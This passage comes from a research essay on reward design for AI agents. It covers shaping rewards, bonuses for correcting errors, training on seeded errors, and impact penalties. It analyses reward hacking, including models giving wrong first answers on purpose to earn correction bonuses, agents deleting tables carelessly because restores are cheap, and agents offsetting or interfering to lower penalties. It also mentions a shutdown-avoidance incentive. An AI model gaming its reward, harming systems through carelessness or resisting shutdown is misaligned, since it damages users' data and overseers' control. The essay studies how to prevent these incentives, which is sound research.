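An agent that does nothing for two steps remains in s and earns

[γΦ(s) − Φ(s)] + γ[γΦ(s) − Φ(s)] = (γ² − 1)Φ(s)

The extra reward is therefore the same whether the agent deletes and restores the table or leaves it alone.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and Φ(s) = 10. If Φ(d) is 0, the deletion earns −10 and the restore earns 9, which is worth 8.1 after discounting, for a total of −1.9. If the developer considers the deletion a catastrophe and sets Φ(d) to −1,000, the deletion earns −910 and the restore is worth 908.1 after discounting. The total is still −1.9, the same as for waiting.

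The cancellation works for a path of any length. Each state's potential enters once when the agent arrives and again, with the opposite sign, when it leaves. After N steps, only the two ends are left:

γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

The agent can change its final state but not its starting state. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) explains that this leftover term can alter which policy is best when a task ends after a limited number of steps. The established correction is to set the potential to zero at the final step. Every attempt from the same starting state then receives the same added total, −Φ(starting state), whatever the agent did in between, so the addition can't change which attempt is best.

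Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. They trace several well-known failures of shaping to rewards without this form. Forbes and colleagues describe one of them, a soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain the boat's circling the same way, with the points for targets as the faulty shaping reward.

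### Why the remedy stops farming but not carelessness

In the last section's example, a bonus of 5 for each restore made deliberate deletion profitable. If the developer replaces the bonus with a potential-based reward, the deletion loses 3 points on average, as it did with no bonus. The agent no longer has a reason to cause damage, which answers the strong claim.

The weak claim still holds. A potential-based reward doesn't change how much reward the agent gives up by being careful or how much it loses on average from an accident, so the agent still gets more reward by being careless. Giving the damaged state a lower potential doesn't help, because Φ(d) cancels, and briefly losing a table of test accounts has the same effect on the total reward as briefly losing the whole customer database.

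Keeping the potential at the final step helps only a little. Without discounting, an agent that leaves the table deleted then loses Φ(s) − Φ(d), which acts as a penalty for unrepaired damage. In the example, that difference would have to exceed 170 points for a careful agent to outscore a careless one.

Forbes and colleagues extend the method to potentials that depend on the full record of an attempt, so a restored database can have a lower potential than one the agent never damaged. But they design the extension to preserve the original best policies, and with a final potential of zero the total is the same as before. Carelessness therefore remains the best policy if it was the best under the original reward.

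A step penalty, by contrast, doesn't cancel out when the agent returns to the intact database. Ng and colleagues' result implies that such a penalty may change which policy is best. The penalty is meant to do this, because the original reward doesn't account for carelessness. If the original reward were right, the change would be a defect.

In basic GRPO, without discounting and with a final potential of zero, a potential-based reward adds the same amount to every attempt in the group, so subtracting the group mean removes it completely. The reward can guide learning only if the trainer credits actions individually. It can then be useful, because the agent gets an immediate signal that a restore was progress. In their grid-crossing experiments, Ng and colleagues used the estimated number of remaining moves to set the potential. Forbes and colleagues report that this kind of shaping made the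 agent learn faster.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The boat gave up the race to collect points, whereas a careless database agent does the job its user asked for, and may do it sooner than a careful one. Amodei and colleagues treat this sort of failure separately, as a *negative side effect*. In their example, a robot has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water because the vase is in the way. Its reward covers the box and leaves out the vase, so the robot isn't gaming the reward.

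The careless agent is more like this robot than the boat, but the robot's reward would not change if it broke a vase, whereas a final-state check would detect a missing customer table. The agent can take the risk largely because it can usually restore the table. Skalse and colleagues' definition includes all of these cases, since it requires only that the proxy and the true reward rank two policies in opposite orders. Whether carelessness counts as reward hacking therefore depends partly on the definition. Either way, it needs a different remedy, because removing a bonus can stop an agent from causing damage in order to repair it, but doesn't add the penalty that the reward left out.

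The two claims also differ in whether the agent needs the accidents. The bicycle agent needed its detours because it had to ride away before it could be rewarded for riding back. In the weak form, the agent would do better without accidents, but it accepts them because avoiding them isn't worth the effort.

To detect reward hacking, Amodei and colleagues suggest trip wires, weaknesses that designers deliberately leave in place to see whether an agent exploits them. A developer could offer a bonus for restores and count how often the agent deletes a table it had already identified as the wrong one. That test might catch an agent that farms repairs, but it would miss one that has stopped checking and deletes the wrong tables by mistake. To find that agent, the developer would have to measure how often it checks before deleting and whether that rate falls during training.

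The third difference is that the repair is useful. Nobody benefits when a boat hits the same three targets again, so OpenAI could have rewarded progress round the course instead of hitting targets without losing anything it wanted. But a company that has lost a customer table benefits when an agent restores it. If an employee had deleted the table by mistake, a bonus for restoring it would reward useful work and give the agent no reason to delete tables itself, provided it couldn't earn the same bonus for repairing damage it had caused.

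A potential-based reward can distinguish repairing damage the agent found from repairing damage it caused, without any record of who caused it, if the developer doesn't discount or set the potential to zero at the final step. An agent that starts with a damaged database and repairs it earns Φ(s) − Φ(d), where s is the intact state and d is the damaged one. If the agent instead damages an intact database and then repairs it, it ends in the state where it began and earns nothing extra.

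## Experiments in training models to correct errors

Developers can also introduce the damage themselves, so they know the agent didn't cause it. Some researchers train models to correct errors planted in this way, while others reward models for correcting their own mistakes. Nearly all of this work concerns written answers and reasoning, where a mistake harms nobody. It is still the closest direct evidence on recovery credit, because the rewards are similar and small details of the training determine whether a model can gain reward by making errors and then correcting them.

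### A bonus for improving on the first answer

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to fix a common weakness of language models, which often made their answers worse when they reviewed them. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of competition mathematics problems right at first and 41.4% after reviewing its answers. It corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of the problems but replaced right answers with wrong ones on 15.8%.

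SCoRe, a two-attempt training method, follows every first answer with a warning that the solution might contain an error, whether or not it does. With ordinary reinforcement learning and no bonus for improving on the first answer, both answers got better but the gap between them did not widen, because the model learned to leave its first answer unchanged.

The bonus for improvement, α(r₂ − r₁), was meant to prevent this. The rewards for the two answers, r₁ and r₂, are 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and α was 10 in the actual training runs. A model that is right both times still earns 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, but one that starts wrong and then corrects itself earns 0 + 1 + 10 = 11. The model would therefore earn more by getting its first answer wrong on purpose whenever it can fix it afterwards.

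According to an appendix, however, the algorithm credited each answer only with its own immediate reward, not with these totals. The bonus therefore affected how the model learned to write its second answer but not its first. A first answer earned 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, regardless of the second.

The table shows the difference this makes. Its last column gives results from a side experiment in which later reward also counted towards the first answer, with α set to 1 and a discount factor of 0.8.

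| First answer, second answer | Total reward, α = 10 | Credit to first answer in SCoRe | Credit to first answer in the side experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, right | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Wrong, right | 11 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Right, wrong | −9 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the side experiment, the model again learned to leave its first answer alone, which is the opposite of the exploit. This is only weak evidence about whether a model would learn the exploit, because starting wrong would have earned less reward than starting right. Let γ be the discount factor, let α set the bonus for a correction, and suppose the second answer is sure to be right. Starting right then earns 1 + γ and starting wrong earns γ(1 + α), so starting wrong earns more only if γα is above 1. In the side experiment, γα was 0.8. With α at 10, starting wrong would have earned more at any discount factor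 above 0.1.

An agent trained with basic GRPO wouldn't have SCoRe's protection, because GRPO applies one score to everything in an attempt. Suppose four attempts at a problem receive rewards of 11, 2, 2 and 0. The attempt that received 11 began with a wrong answer, and the two that received 2 were right from the start. The four advantages are about +1.7, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.9, so the update would make that wrong first answer more probable and both of the attempts that were right from the start less probable.

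A potential-based reward would remove this incentive. Let the potential be α after a right answer and 0 otherwise. The first answer then earns a bonus of αr₁ and the second earns α(r₂ − r₁), which add up to αr₂ whatever the first answer was. SCoRe gives only the second bonus. If it also gave the first, then with α = 10, being right twice would earn 12 in total and correcting a wrong first answer would still earn 11.

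SCoRe also penalizes the model for drifting from the base model it started from. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. In the first stage of training, only the second answer earns reward, and a strict penalty (β = 0.1 for mathematics) keeps the first answer close to what the base model would write. In the second stage, both answers earn reward, the bonus applies, and β is 0.01.

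The drift penalty keeps the first answer stable while the model learns to correct it, but it would be a weak defence against deliberate mistakes. If the base model gets a problem wrong half the time, a trained model that kept the base model's wrong answers and dropped its right ones would diverge from it by only ln 2, or about 0.7. Even with the stricter weight, the penalty would be 0.07 points, compared with a gain of 9 from the exploit. For a problem the base model gets wrong once in 100 attempts, the penalty would be about 0.46 points. Crediting each answer separately therefore did much more to prevent the exploit than the drift penalty could have.

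SCoRe training improved the model's first answers to mathematics problems. The trained model got 60.0% right on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. When Kumar and colleagues removed only the bonus, the figures were 60.0% and 62.6%, so the bonus improved second answers without making first answers worse. On HumanEval, a programming test, first answers fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of only two problems out of 164.

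### An exploit that researchers have seen

Models do sometimes learn to give a wrong first answer. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Soheil Abbasloo and Peng Cheng of Microsoft Research describe an obvious way to exploit rewards for correction, where the model degrades its first answer so that there is always something to correct, and write that this "has been observed in this codebase". They don't say how often, in which model or under which version of the reward, so this is only an anecdote, but it is still the closest thing to direct evidence for the strong claim.

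Their own method trains a model to recognize when it should change its answer. The model answers a question and then, in a separate context, argues against its answer without seeing the correct one. Back in its original role, it judges whether the objection's answer is right and gives a final answer. A program checks everything against the reference answer. GRPO doesn't train the model on the text of the objection, but it scores the exchange as a whole, so the first answer shares in the reward for correcting it.

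The size of the rewards protects the first answer here. A right first answer and a right final answer each earn 1, and a correct judgment of the objection earns 0.4. The model loses 0.5 if it abandons a right answer or stays wrong after a correct objection. A right final answer counts double when both the first answer and the objection were wrong.

A model that is right throughout and judges the objection correctly earns 2.4. One that starts wrong and accepts a correct objection earns 1.4. A model that starts wrong can also earn 2.4 by rejecting a wrong objection and finding the right answer itself. This is hard, since the trained version of Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer in only 4.3% of cases where both earlier answers were wrong.

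One variant came closer to rewarding a wrong first answer. It halved the reward for a right first answer and added 0.3 for a correction the model made itself. By the published weights, starting wrong could earn up to 2.7, while being right throughout earned 1.9. Even so, the model trained with this variant got 70.6% of first answers right, compared with 71.0% under the main reward, a difference of one question in 327. The result comes from a single training run, but it fits the earlier calculation, in which a bonus made deliberate damage profitable only if repairs usually succeeded.

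Abbasloo and Cheng ran several checks for the exploit. The most relevant is first-answer accuracy, which they averaged over nine public benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, first answers right | Gemma-2 9B, first answers right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 53.3% | 27.0% |
| Rewarded for a single answer only | 54.1% | 37.0% |
| SCoRe, re-run with α = 10 | 55.3% | 32.9% |
| Their method | 55.6% | 36.9% |

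A rise in accuracy over the base model doesn't rule out the exploit, since accuracy might have risen further without it. The row for single answers is a better comparison, because those models weren't rewarded for corrections. The full method did about as well or better on both models, so these runs seem to have avoided the exploit. We can't tell from them how often it appears under other rewards, or how large a bonus has to be to produce it.

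Another check measured how often the final answer copied the objection's answer. This happened 69% of the time when the model received no reward for its judgment or final answer, and about 40% of the time in the versions that rewarded a correct judgment. The models were therefore not raising their scores by deferring more often. Abbasloo and Cheng note that a model that stubbornly refused good objections would pass all their checks, so they penalize that separately.

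The SCoRe result for Gemma looks more suspicious. Its first answers were about four points less accurate than those of the other trained versions, and about 5% of them were unreadable during training, compared with under 2% elsewhere. An unreadable first answer counts as wrong, so the model can earn a bonus by correcting it. According to the appendix, rewards were per turn with no discounting across turns, which leaves open whether the bonus also counted towards the first answer. A more ordinary explanation is that SCoRe holds first answers close to the base model's for the first half of training, so they had only 50 steps to improve. Results also varied a lot between runs, and the Qwen version shows no such deficit.

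Outcome-only scoring has the same weakness with written answers as with databases. Abbasloo and Cheng point out that a reward based only on final correctness is the same whether a model keeps a right answer throughout or drops it and then regains it.

They also found that training on single answers can make a model more accurate but also more likely to give up right answers when challenged. Over 290 steps, first-answer accuracy rose from 67.6% to 71.4%, while the share of right answers given up under challenge rose from 31.8% to 38.9%. This doesn't show that training rewarded the model for dropping and regaining answers, because this version never practised giving a second answer.

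### Supplying the mistake

A *seeded error* is a mistake that trainers place in the agent's history or environment for the agent to recover from. For the database agent, the trainers could delete the customer table themselves and start four attempts from that point. If two attempts restore the table and two fail, actions in the successful attempts get an advantage of +1 and actions in the failed ones get −1. The update leaves out the deletion because the model didn't choose it, so the agent can learn to restore tables without learning to delete them.

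*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Smith and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to models that write out their reasoning before answering. These models tend to continue in the direction their reasoning starts. When the researchers started each model's reasoning with 200 words from the least safe model in a family, the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell sharply, from 72% to 35% for the safest model in the family.

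Their method, RECAP, uses this weakness. For a harmful request, the trainers begin the model's reasoning with text from another model that tends to help. For a harmless request, they begin it with text from a model that refuses too much. The trained model writes the rest and earns reward only for its final response, so it has to correct the supplied reasoning. Training updates the model only on what it wrote after the supplied text. About half of the safety-related prompts come with supplied reasoning, and none of the mathematics prompts do.

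Peng and colleagues compare RECAP with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, trained on the same prompts without the supplied text. When harmful requests came with flawed reasoning already in place, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave safe answers to 79.2% of them after DAPO training and 98.7% after RECAP. The improvement carried over to prompts with no supplied reasoning. On WildJailbreak, a set of requests that disguise their harmful purpose, the model answered 72.9% safely after DAPO and 88.8% after RECAP. The RECAP model also refused fewer harmless requests.

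The model improved only when the supplied reasoning was wrong. When the trainers supplied safe reasoning, the model could just continue it, and it became less safe than with no supplied text. Lengthening the flawed passage helped up to about 500 words, but at 700 words both safety and helpfulness declined.

RECAP supplies mistakes from another model, whereas *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses mistakes that the model makes itself during training. A separate guard model reads the reasoning as it appears and labels each token (a word or piece of a word) as safe or unsafe. If it finds two unsafe tokens in a row, the trainers cut the reasoning at the earliest unsafe token and store everything up to that point. Later attempts start from the stored text, and reward for a safe final answer reinforces only the continuation. The store has a fixed size, so new mistakes replace old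 ones and the model practises correcting the kinds it currently makes.

The table shows the share of safe responses in Zhang and colleagues' tests on two sets of disguised harmful requests. The DeepSeek models are smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1.

| Model | Test | DAPO, no supplied errors | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek Qwen-7B | WildJailbreak | 70.5% | 74.9% | 91.3% |
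| DeepSeek Qwen-7B | Fortress | 66.4% | 69.5% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek Llama-8B | WildJailbreak | 87.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek Llama-8B | Fortress | 74.2% | 81.5% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | WildJailbreak | 82.8% | 80.2% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fortress | 62.7% | 62.5% | 77.2% |

Every model improved when it practised on its own mistakes, but Qwen3-8B did not improve when it practised on another model's. On a harder test, in which the supplied reasoning drifts towards a harmful request, Self-ReSET produced safe responses in 23.5% of cases with the Qwen-7B model and 37% with the Llama model, compared with 2% and 10.5% for RECAP.

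However, both methods must start an attempt from supplied or stored text to keep credit for the recovery from also going to the mistake. Ordinary attempts, in which the model writes all of its reasoning, still use outcome-only scoring. The reward depends only on the final response, so a model that begins to plan a harmful answer and then stops gets the same reward as one that never began.

We can't tell from the published measures whether this matters. Peng and colleagues found signs of self-reflection, such as revising an earlier claim, in 74.2% of the 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning on WildJailbreak, compared with 43.9% after DAPO. The model may have been catching more of its mistakes, or making more mistakes that it then caught. Zhang and colleagues report a higher recovery rate, meaning the share of unsafe reasoning that still ends in a safe answer, but that rate can rise even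 if unsafe reasoning becomes more common. Counting how often the models' reasoning starts badly, before and after training, would settle the question.

In these experiments a bad start is only text, so it may do no harm if the final answer is safe. A bad start is more serious for an agent with tools, which may already have deleted the wrong files by the time it changes course. The trainers could address this by adding a step penalty to ordinary attempts and having the agent practise recovery separately, starting from saved states.

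### Recovery from damage on a real computer

Li and colleagues come closer to the database case, because their agents operate a desktop computer. Their benchmark, BackBench, has 50 scenarios. In each one, a script puts an Ubuntu machine into a harmful state before the agent takes over. In one scenario, a spreadsheet of confidential employee data has been posted in a company's public chat channel instead of the accountants' private one. The agent has to remove the message, check who still has access, share the file in the right place and tell the people affected. The agent gets 15 steps in half of the scenarios and 50 in the rest.

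To find out what good recovery looks like, the researchers showed people pairs of recovery plans and collected 1,130 judgments of which was better. People generally preferred quick plans aimed at the immediate problem, even if these were less thorough or did less for the long term. But when two people judged the same pair, their agreement was only slightly better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement.

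Li and colleagues then trained a small model to predict these preferences. At test time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed ten plans for each scenario, and the small model picked one to carry out. Human judges preferred the resulting recoveries to those of unaided Sonnet 67% of the time. When GPT-4.1 picked the plan instead, using written criteria, the recoveries were preferred to unaided Sonnet's 61% of the time.

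Sonnet itself wasn't trained on the preferences, so it had no chance to learn to cause damage. The experiment shows that a developer can improve recovery by choosing better plans, without rewarding the agent for recovering.

If a developer used the preference model as a training reward, the starting state would matter a great deal. The judges compared two plans for repairing the same damage, and never compared a repair with leaving the machine intact. The score can therefore rank repairs, but it can't measure how much worse a good repair is than no accident. Rewarding that score would be safe enough in attempts that always start with scripted damage, provided the agent couldn't raise its score by doing more damage. In ordinary attempts, it would add a bonus that only agents with something to repair could earn. Li and colleagues similarly warn that easy recovery could weaken people's incentive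 to invest in prevention.

### Whether practice on supplied errors carries over

There is a good reason to doubt that seeded errors will teach an agent to handle its own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and recorded how often the model corrected it. The mistakes ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to errors in long mathematical solutions. He defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

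1 − (correction rate in the model's own reply) / (correction rate in the user's message)

Across 14 models, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. At that rate, a model that corrected 80% of the mistakes in users' messages would correct about 28% of the same mistakes in its own reply.

This finding is only a limited objection to training with seeded errors. Tsui wrote both kinds of mistake into the conversation, so the model made neither of them, and they differed only in where they appeared. That suggests trainers should put a seeded error in the agent's own history, as RECAP does, rather than in a user's report of a problem. The blind spot also seems easy to reduce. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake cut it by 89.3%, and the one reasoning model that had learned through reinforcement learning didn't have it. Tsui suggests that the blind spot arises because most models learn from human examples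 that rarely contain a mistake and its correction. Current agents have had much more reinforcement learning than most of the models in this test, so the average probably overstates their problem.

A mismatch between the mistakes a model is trained on and the mistakes it makes itself may be harder to fix. Kumar and colleagues trained a model to imitate corrections, using pairs of wrong and right answers from the original model. As training went on, it got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's errors but worse at correcting its own. With code, this kind of training raised the repair rate on another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost as high as SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the imitating model reviewed its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, while SCoRe's rose from 52.4% to 64.6%.

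RECAP's success on ordinary prompts shows that training on supplied errors can still transfer when the model works out its own recovery instead of just imitating one. Self-ReSET's advantage over RECAP suggests that training on the model's own errors transfers better. For a tool-using agent, trainers could save the whole environment just after the agent makes a mistake and start new attempts from there, much as *SecondChance* does in its tests. These attempts would teach the agent to recover from mistakes it actually makes, but trainers would need to penalize the original attempt separately, or the agent could still gain reward by making mistakes and fixing them.

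An agent also needs practice in situations where nothing has gone wrong. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained a model only on examples in which a wrong answer was revised to a right one. The model then changed right answers to wrong ones on 19.6% of problems, up from 15.8% before training. Adding examples in which the first and revised answers were both right reduced this to 2.2%. Similarly, when Peng and colleagues supplied flawed initial reasoning for every safety prompt, the model didn't learn to start safely on its own, and it was less safe than when only some prompts had flawed beginnings. A database agent that practised only on damaged databases might likewise learn to restore tables that nobody had deleted, or fail to learn the checks that prevent a wrong deletion.

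The penalties need a similar balance. When Abbasloo and Cheng raised the penalty for ignoring a correct objection from 0.5 to 2, the model accepted correct objections 6.5 percentage points more often but kept its right answers 5.3 points less often.

### The experiment that is still missing

None of these experiments trains a tool-using agent with recovery credit and also counts its unsafe steps. SCoRe and *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* reward corrections to written answers. RECAP and Self-ReSET reward recovery from unsafe reasoning. Li and colleagues use real software but don't train the agent. Shen's experiments count violations by tool-using agents, but those agents can't repair their violations. The prediction that recovery credit could teach an agent to delete tables carelessly, or to delete them in order to restore them, is therefore based on theory.

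A direct test would be fairly simple to build. Researchers could train copies of one agent on the same database tasks, always starting with an intact database, and vary only the scoring rule. One copy would be scored on the final state, another would also get a bonus for each restore, and a third would lose points for each step. They would count wrong deletions and skipped checks throughout training.

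Experiments could also vary how easy it is to undo a mistake, for example by giving some agents a reliable restore command and others only an old backup. If the weak claim is right, agents scored on the final state will check less as undoing becomes easier, provided that checking reduces their reward. If the strong claim is right, agents with a large enough bonus will start deleting tables they have already identified as the wrong ones. If neither happened after long training in which accidents and successful restores were both common, that would be good evidence that the incentive is weaker in practice than the arithmetic implies.

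## The comparison with impact penalties: when undoing is good and when it is not

Researchers have run experiments on an incentive similar to recovery credit, though with much simpler agents. In the late 2010s, several groups wanted a general way to prevent side effects, such as a robot knocking over a vase while carrying a box. No designer can list everything an agent should leave alone, so these groups tried penalizing the agent for any change to the world. Some of these penalties gave agents a reason to undo what they had just done, which was sometimes what the designer wanted and sometimes the opposite.

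An *impact penalty* is a term in the reward that charges an agent for how far it changes the world from some reference state, called the *baseline*. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward at each step as

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

where d measures the deviation and β sets how much it costs. Walking through a vase saves an agent only a little time, so a moderate penalty makes it go round. An agent that has to make an omelette must break eggs, and the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

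They compare three baselines:

- The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action, with all its earlier actions left in place.

Suppose customers change their addresses while the database agent is working. Those changes are deviations from the starting state, so the agent could lower its penalty by reversing them. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. They tested it in a gridworld, a simulated world made of squares, where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. With the starting-state baseline and two of their three deviation measures, the agent took the sushi off the belt before the person could eat it. The other two baselines avoided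 this because the person would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

### Saving the vase and then breaking it

The inaction baseline has a different flaw. It can encourage *offsetting*, which means undoing the effects of one's own earlier actions, often to lower an impact penalty. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a vase moves along a belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. If the agent had never acted, the vase would be broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The baseline therefore penalizes the agent at every remaining step unless it puts the vase back on the belt to break.

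The strength of the penalty doesn't matter much. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step on which the world differs from the baseline, and takes the vase off with 16 steps left. If it leaves the vase safe, it scores 50 − 16 = 34. If it puts the vase back and the world matches the baseline again after 4 steps, it scores 50 − 4 = 46. With a penalty of 0.1 points per step, the scores are 48.4 and 49.6, so breaking the vase still scores higher. Above 12.5 points per step, the agent scores highest by never touching the vase, which then breaks anyway.

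Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and reported the best result for each design. They scaled the results so that 1 means the agent behaved as intended and 0 means the vase broke. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, so the penalties caused the problem. Every design with the starting-state or stepwise baseline also did well. With the inaction baseline, the result depended on how the designers measured deviation.

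*Unreachability* measures how hard it is to get from the current state to the baseline state. *Relative reachability* measures how much harder other states are to reach than they would be from the baseline, averaged over all states. *Attainable utility* compares how much reward the agent could earn on other tasks from the current state and from the baseline. The discounted versions count a state as less reachable the more steps it takes to get there, while the undiscounted ones measure only whether the agent can get there at all.

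| Deviation measure | Result with the inaction baseline |
| --- | --- |
| Unreachability, discounted | Vase broken (score 0) |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Vase saved |
| Relative reachability, discounted, counting losses only | Vase broken (score 0) |
| Relative reachability, discounted, counting gains and losses | Vase broken (score 0) |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, counting losses only | Vase saved |
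| Relative reachability, undiscounted, counting gains and losses | Vase broken |
| Attainable utility, discounted, counting losses only | Vase saved some of the time |
| Attainable utility, discounted, counting gains and losses | Vase broken |

Krakovna and colleagues suspect the result was mixed because training hadn't fully converged. The undiscounted measures that saved the vase did so because the agent can always put it back on the belt. Taking it off is therefore reversible and carries no penalty, so the agent has nothing to offset.

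That is a poor solution for the database agent. If last night's backup can restore the customer table exactly, the agent can still reach every state of the database after deleting it. An undiscounted measure would therefore not penalize the deletion, even if the agent never restored the table. A discounted measure would penalize it only slightly. With the experiments' discount of 0.99 per step, the unreachability of the intact database is about 0.10 if a restore takes 10 steps and 0.02 if it takes 2. An agent that learned to restore tables faster would be penalized less for deleting them, the same link between skill and carelessness as in the earlier argument.

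### The door that the agent should close

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues favoured the stepwise baseline, which penalises each change only once, when the agent makes it. Once the vase is off the belt, the baseline for the next step also has it off the belt, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

A simple stepwise comparison would miss delayed harm. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. *Inaction rollouts* address this by simulating two futures, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start. The agent is penalized for the difference as soon as it acts.

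Two years later, much of the same group recommended the inaction baseline instead. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that must open the front door to go to a store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The agent should close the door, which means undoing one of its own actions.

The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door. The rollout assumes that the agent does nothing after opening the door, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, even if it is about to close it. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty, and closing it only takes time. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with a world where the agent never left home and the vase is intact, so closing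 the door avoids a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues analyzed this case in theory but didn't include it in their experiments.

Their own method replaces the penalty with a reward for keeping future tasks possible. The agent gets the full reward if it could do each possible future task at least as easily as if it had done nothing so far. This reward wouldn't make the database agent careful either. After an exact restore, every future task is as easy as before, so the careless route would earn almost the same extra reward as the careful one, losing only a little for the time when the table was missing.

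Choosing a baseline is still a matter of judgment. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline because that baseline doesn't penalize an action more than once and never penalizes doing nothing.

### Why a baseline can't separate good undoing from bad

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, distinguish the vase on the belt from the open door by how each effect relates to the task. The vase's safety is a consequence of completing the task, and such consequences are often the reason for having the task done. The open door is only a means of getting to the store. An agent should not undo the first kind of effect but should be free to undo the second.

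A baseline is a state of the world, so it doesn't show which effects should be undone. Both the safe vase and the open door are departures from the world in which the agent never acted. The inaction baseline therefore encourages the agent to undo both, while the stepwise baseline encourages it to undo neither. *Low impact agency* (2023) adds that an agent with the inaction baseline would reverse its actions as far as possible without considering whether the reversal itself does harm.

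Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the inaction baseline and relying on the task reward to distinguish good undoing from bad. The designer would reward the agent in every state where the vase is intact, instead of once for taking it off the belt. If that reward is larger than the penalty, the agent loses more by putting the vase back than it gains by avoiding the penalty. Outcome-only scoring protects the database task in a similar way, because an agent that deletes the test accounts and then restores them to reduce its penalty fails the final check. So although this scoring rule overlooks a repaired accident, it is quite good at preventing an agent from undoing the task itself.

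Lindner and colleagues object that a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other damage it does in reaching the rewarded states. Some tasks also have no final state to reward, because the agent earns its reward gradually. And if the agent keeps earning reward after it has finished, it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. A single check when the agent stops would avoid this last problem, because running for longer would earn nothing more, but it wouldn't solve the other two.

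Lindner and colleagues call offsetting an unsolved problem and sketch a possible approach. A designer with a diagram of what causes what in the environment could prevent the agent from interfering with the consequences of reaching the goal, and let it undo everything else. Someone would have to supply the diagram, and they leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a goal state. The approach also wouldn't discourage carelessness. The wrongful deletion of the customer table isn't a consequence of reaching the goal, so the agent could restore the table and avoid the penalty.

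They also criticize rollouts in which the agent does nothing after its current action. An agent that jumps, for example, would receive a penalty as if it had no plan for landing. They propose simulating what the agent would really do next. That would help with the door, because an agent that was going to close it would no longer receive a penalty for a broken vase. But it would also reduce the penalty for a careless database agent that always restores the tables it wrongly deletes, because the simulation would soon reach an intact database.

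### Which penalties refund a repair

The vase agent undoes an effect that its designer wanted. Nobody wanted the customer table deleted, so restoring it is more like closing the door, and a good scoring rule should encourage both. But the agent going to the store had to open the door, while the reckless database agent could have checked the tables before deleting one. The designer therefore has good reason to discourage the careless deletion, but not opening the door.

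Only some impact penalties do this. Suppose β is 1, and the deviation is 1 while the customer table is missing and 0 otherwise. The table is missing for 3 steps if the agent restores it and for 15 if it doesn't. The figures below leave out the test table, which the agent deletes in every case.

| Impact penalty | Deletes wrong table, restores it | Deletes wrong table, leaves it | Gain from restoring |
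| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inaction baseline, compared only at the end | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Inaction baseline, compared at every step | −3 | −15 | 12 |
| Stepwise baseline, counting losses only | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Stepwise baseline, counting gains and losses | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A penalty on the final deviation is the same as a standing-damage penalty. It works like recovery credit, because restoring the table cancels the whole penalty.

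If the penalty compares states at every step, restoring the table stops further penalties but doesn't reverse earlier ones, so the agent still loses points for an accident. The loss depends on how long the damage lasts, and an agent that could restore the table in one step would lose only 1 point. The vase experiments used this kind of penalty, and the agent gained from offsetting by avoiding penalties for the rest of the episode.

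Under the stepwise baseline, repairing damage doesn't cancel the earlier penalty. If the baseline counts only losses, it acts as a step penalty, and the agent has no reason to repair damage unless the task reward provides one. If it also counts gains, it penalizes the repair, because restoring a table changes the world more than doing nothing does. The agent in the example would then do better by leaving the customer table deleted. Attainable utility usually counts changes in both directions, so this design isn't unusual.

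### Agents that undo changes they didn't make

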